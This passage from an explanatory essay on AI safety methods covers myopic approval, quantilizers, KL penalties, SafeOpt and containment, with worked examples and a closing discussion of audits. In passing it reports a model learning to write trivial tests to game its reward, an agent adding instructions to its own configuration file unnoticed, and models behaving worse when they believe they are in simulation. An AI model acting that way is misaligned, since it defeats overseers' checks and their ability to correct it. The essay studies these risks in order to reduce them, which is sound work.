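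Developers can also adjust how much the approval depends on results. In the strictest version that Farquhar and colleagues list, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, they judge whether the action would be useful if the agent continued, which allows plans that they understand but couldn't carry out. They could loosen approval further by simulating the rest of the plan and approving whatever works in the simulation. If they score the action by its real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet measured how safety and creativity change across this range in a realistic task.

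### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

A quantilizer limits how far a system can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the system starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The system ranks the actions by how well it expects them to turn out and keeps the top-ranked ones whose probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With *q* = 1, it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0, it comes close to always choosing the action it ranks highest.

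The method limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, *P*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, and *c*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by *q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

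$$P(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q} \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely actions, one of which is disastrous. Picking at random causes a disaster 1 time in 100,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the 1,000 actions with the highest scores. In the worst case, the disastrous action is one of them, and the quantilizer picks it 1 time in 1,000. If that action had the highest score, a system that maximised the score would pick it every time.

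The table shows how this limit changes with *q*. It also gives the chosen action's average score, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary actions, if the scores follow a bell curve.

| *q* | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 10 |

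Each tenfold cut in *q* allows ten times as much harm but adds less to the score than the cut before it. The first steps away from imitating people therefore add the most to the score for the harm they allow.

The same limit applies to discoveries. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play Move 37 with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that used human play as its trusted distribution would have played the move at most 1% of the time, no matter how highly it rated the move. To play it every time, the quantilizer would have needed a *q* of 0.0001 or less. At 0.0001, it could also make a disastrous choice 10,000 times as often as a person.

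The calculation requires knowing the expected harm of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, points out that nobody has explained where trusted distributions come from or how to estimate their expected harm. It also warns that reducing *q* seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Testing may give little warning, because if each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a developer who runs 100 trials has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

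Repeated decisions can weaken the limit drastically. A system that makes two decisions, each with *q* = 0.01, can make a particular pair of actions 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as it would be if people were choosing. If people would choose a disastrous pair 1 time in 100,000, the system might choose it 1 time in 10. With a third decision, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the system. The problem arises only for harms that depend on a combination of actions. If each action does separate damage, the total still can't exceed 100 times the ordinary level.

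One remedy is to treat the whole series of decisions as a single choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for a standard model of sequential decisions and gives a reasonably efficient way to compute the result. But the developer then needs a trusted distribution over entire plans, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If a person's usual choices carry a 5% risk of disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 puts no useful limit on the risk.

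The guarantee also assumes that the score's large errors all go in one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result if the score may greatly overrate actions but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If the limit applies to overrating instead, either pure imitation or pure maximizing gives a better guarantee.

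Carey also tested the method in three simulated games, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. One rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward when its real task was to travel without falling. Systems that maximised the score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them. In the robot game, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than imitating human players, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Surprisingly, one of those two was pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had learned from a limited number of human games and only approximated the ideal method.

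Developers more often use a penalty that grows with the average difference between a model's behaviour and that of an earlier, trusted version. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for a quantilizer is ln(1/*q*), or about 4.6 when *q* = 0.01. But a limit on the average still allows a large change in one rare action. In the example where people choose a disastrous action 1 time in 100,000, a model could choose it about 46% of the time, keep the other actions in the same proportions, and still not exceed a divergence of 4.6, whereas the quantilizer could choose it at most 0.1% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also object that this kind of distance is not directly related to how dangerous or surprising an action is.

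Research on language models has made such limits more selective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lets a model move further from its starting point where the reward model's predictions remain valid. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of training and updated the reward model between them. The more accurate feedback eased the tradeoff but did not remove it. The model exploited errors in the reward less, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less room to optimise.

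### Expanding a safe region step by step

SafeOpt starts from a few options that people know to be safe and gradually adds others. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for problems where every trial must be safe, and tested it on film recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. The method can serve as a hard boundary that widens as evidence comes in.

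SafeOpt estimates how safe each option is and how uncertain that estimate is. It also relies on a slope bound, the most that safety can change per unit of distance between two options. Suppose an option is safe if its safety score is at least 0. If *l*(*z*) is a cautious estimate of the score of a known option *z*, then, as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) sets out for robots, the method certifies another option *a* when

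$$l(z) - L \times \text{distance}(z, a) \ge 0$$

where *L* is the slope bound. If the known option has a safety margin of 1 and the slope bound is 2, safety can't run out within a distance of 1/2 = 0.5. The method can therefore certify every option within that radius without trying it.

To see where this stops, suppose there is one adjustable number *x*, such as the strength of an electrical stimulus, and measurements are perfect. The true safety score is 1 at *x* = 0 and falls steadily to 0 at *x* = 1. Between 1 and 2 it is negative, so those settings are unsafe. Beyond 2 it is positive again, and the best setting is *x* = 4.

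The search starts at 0, where the margin of 1 certifies settings up to 0.5. It then tries 0.5, where the margin of 0.5 certifies settings up to 0.75. At 0.75, the margin of 0.25 certifies settings up to 0.875. Each trial covers half of the remaining distance to 1, so the search approaches 1 without passing it.

No choice of trials would get the search across the unsafe valley. The search could certify a setting on the far side from a setting *z* on the near side only if the margin at *z* were large enough to rule out danger over the whole distance between them. Because the valley is closer to *z* than the far side is, the same margin would certify the valley as safe, which is impossible if the slope bound is correct. With more than one adjustable number, the search may find a safe way around the valley, unless the valley surrounds the starting region.

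Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the search will approach the best option it can reach under the safety constraint. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) gives the same limited guarantee for a newer method. Missing the setting at *x* = 4 is purely a discovery cost, because that setting would be safe to use but every path to it runs through settings that aren't safe to try.

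The slope bound is the part a developer can tune. In the example, the true slope is 1, so the bound of 2 is cautious. After ten trials beyond the starting point, the search would still have covered 99.9% of the safe distance. With a bound of 20, it would have covered only about 40%. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports that a worst-case bound chosen in advance is typically so large that the safe region cannot expand. But a bound that is too low removes the guarantee. With a bound of 0.5, the first measurement would certify everything up to *x* = 2 as safe, including the whole valley.

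Recent versions differ in how much they rely on this bound. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants leave it out and use the statistical model's uncertainty to decide what is safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) bases safety on the slope bound alone, because engineers can interpret it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates smoothness separately in different areas. It argues that abrupt changes are most likely in unsafe areas, which the search avoids anyway, so using one bound everywhere makes the search too cautious.

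These changes help a search explore its own side of the valley faster, but they don't take it across. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns tuning communication networks, describes a search that ends when it can find no new safe points and no likely improvement. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still assumes that someone supplies a safe starting set. A second safe starting point on the far side would solve the problem in the example, but someone would already have to know about it.

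For open-ended search, the bigger difficulty is defining distance. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to known safe behaviour, with language models estimating risk where no formula exists. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes that methods like SafeOpt have worked in practice but typically handle only a few adjustable numbers. A computer program has far more, and small edits can have huge effects. Deleting the word "not" from a permission check removes only three letters but may reverse what the program allows. Unless someone finds a measure of distance under which nearby programs do similar amounts of harm, a slope bound for programs would be either false or too large to be useful.

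### Free exploration behind a barrier

Containment lets the search explore freely while people limit what it can affect and which artifacts leave. If the barrier holds, no trial can do damage outside it, however novel the artifact. In a simulation, for example, the search could cross the valley by trying the unsafe settings between 1 and 2, then discover the good one at 4 and give people a reason to test it directly.

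Many systems restrict exploration only partially. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a data centre and can act freely within safe operating limits. Similarly, a developer might let an agent use a computer but prevent it from permanently deleting files. Farquhar and colleagues consider such limits sensible where people know which actions are risky, but think they are hard to set for an agent in the wider world, where there are usually many ways to bring about the same result.

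A barrier can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a security team tells an agent that it is attacking a simulated company, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. The agent could then break into a real company's computers while the testers assumed the damage was part of the exercise.

A barrier that fails unnoticed can be more dangerous than no barrier, because testers allow behaviour in a simulation that they would never permit on the open internet, and a model that believes it is in a simulation may have less reason to hold back.

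A model cut off from the internet during training and testing can still pursue any idea, but the restriction probably limits what it can discover. Without live access, it can't learn how real websites respond or use information that appeared after its copy of the web was made. Developers may also have to grant access later, since an agent that books travel or answers email is useful only if it can act on live systems.

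A perfect barrier would still leave two problems. First, a dangerous artifact can do harm after people let it out. A simulated laboratory can't infect anyone, but a pathogen design produced in it is dangerous as soon as someone reads it. Second, agents keep the habits they acquire inside. In the MONA experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to write trivial tests. This did no harm outside the experiment, but if the developers had released the model, its users would have received that habit along with its skills.

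Simulations also differ from reality. Farquhar and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an agent has no incentive to learn hacks that depend on features the simulation lacks. But the agent will also miss discoveries that depend on those features, and a setting that looks safe in the simulation may not be safe in reality. Containment reduces the number of real trials and makes it easier to choose them well, but somebody still has to decide which ones to allow.

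### Stakes, reversibility and who decides

The right setting depends on how bad a mistake would be, as the quantilizer figures illustrate. Suppose a disaster does *h* units of damage, where one unit is the value of an action one standard deviation better than average. A cautious estimate of each setting's worth is its average score minus *h* times the highest possible chance of disaster. If *h* is 100, the best setting in the table is *q* = 0.01, worth 2.67 − 0.10 = 2.57. If *h* is 10,000, the best is *q* = 0.1, worth 1.75 − 1 = 0.75. If *h* is a million, even imitating people is worth −10, so it would be better not to use the system for that task.

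Sheth and colleagues similarly recommend different balances for different uses. Art and games can allow a lot of exploration with weak safety guarantees. Drug discovery may need slower and more conservative exploration, while self-driving cars need speed and reliability more than novelty. They find that developers have no standard way to justify or record these choices. They also worry that research projects will favour speed and novelty by default.

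A project's field is only a rough guide to the stakes, however. A search for new drug molecules can run almost without restriction in a simulation, with strict limits applying only when someone proposes to make or publish a compound. Conversely, an agent that designs a game may have access to its user's email. It makes more sense to set limits for each action than for the project as a whole.

Reversibility matters because it changes *h*. If a mistake does one unit of damage a day until somebody corrects it, *h* is 2 when the correction comes after two days and 60 when it comes after 60 days. When an OpenClaw agent added instructions to its own configuration file, the new lines were easy to delete, but nobody noticed them for two weeks. An action is reversible in practice only if someone is watching for mistakes and can undo them. People cannot undo some harms, such as the publication of a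 dangerous design, however quickly they notice them.

Restrictions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. In the tool that Morel and colleagues built, users can change their approved region partway through. The program relabels the patterns it has already found, including those outside the old region, and continues without restarting. A developer who stores rejected artifacts securely can recover some of the lost discoveries by loosening the restrictions later, but tightening them can't recall a dangerous artifact that has already been released. This is a reason to start with a narrow region and widen it as evidence accumulates when a harm would be permanent, though doing so for harmless pictures would only waste time.

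That evidence has to include more than an accident-free record. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without one. Nobody can run those trials for a catastrophe outside containment, and trials inside it provide little evidence about how the containment itself might fail.

It makes sense for users to choose the setting when it affects only them. Someone breeding pictures can decide how strange they should be, and a company can decide how adventurous a search for cheaper packaging should be. But when the risk falls mostly on strangers, a developer left to choose the setting is likely to keep loosening it, because the gains from a longer horizon or a smaller *q* are visible immediately, while the added danger may stay hidden for hundreds of trials.

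An outside body could cap the risk from actions that might seriously or permanently harm third parties and let developers choose any level of risk below the cap. Sheth and colleagues call for mandatory audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems and for public consultation about their deployment. For an audit to be meaningful, a developer would have to record the horizon, trusted distribution or starting region it used, who approved each change, and on what evidence. Auditors would also need to ask what the restrictions had excluded, since regulators, like other overseers, hear more about accidents than about discoveries that were never made.
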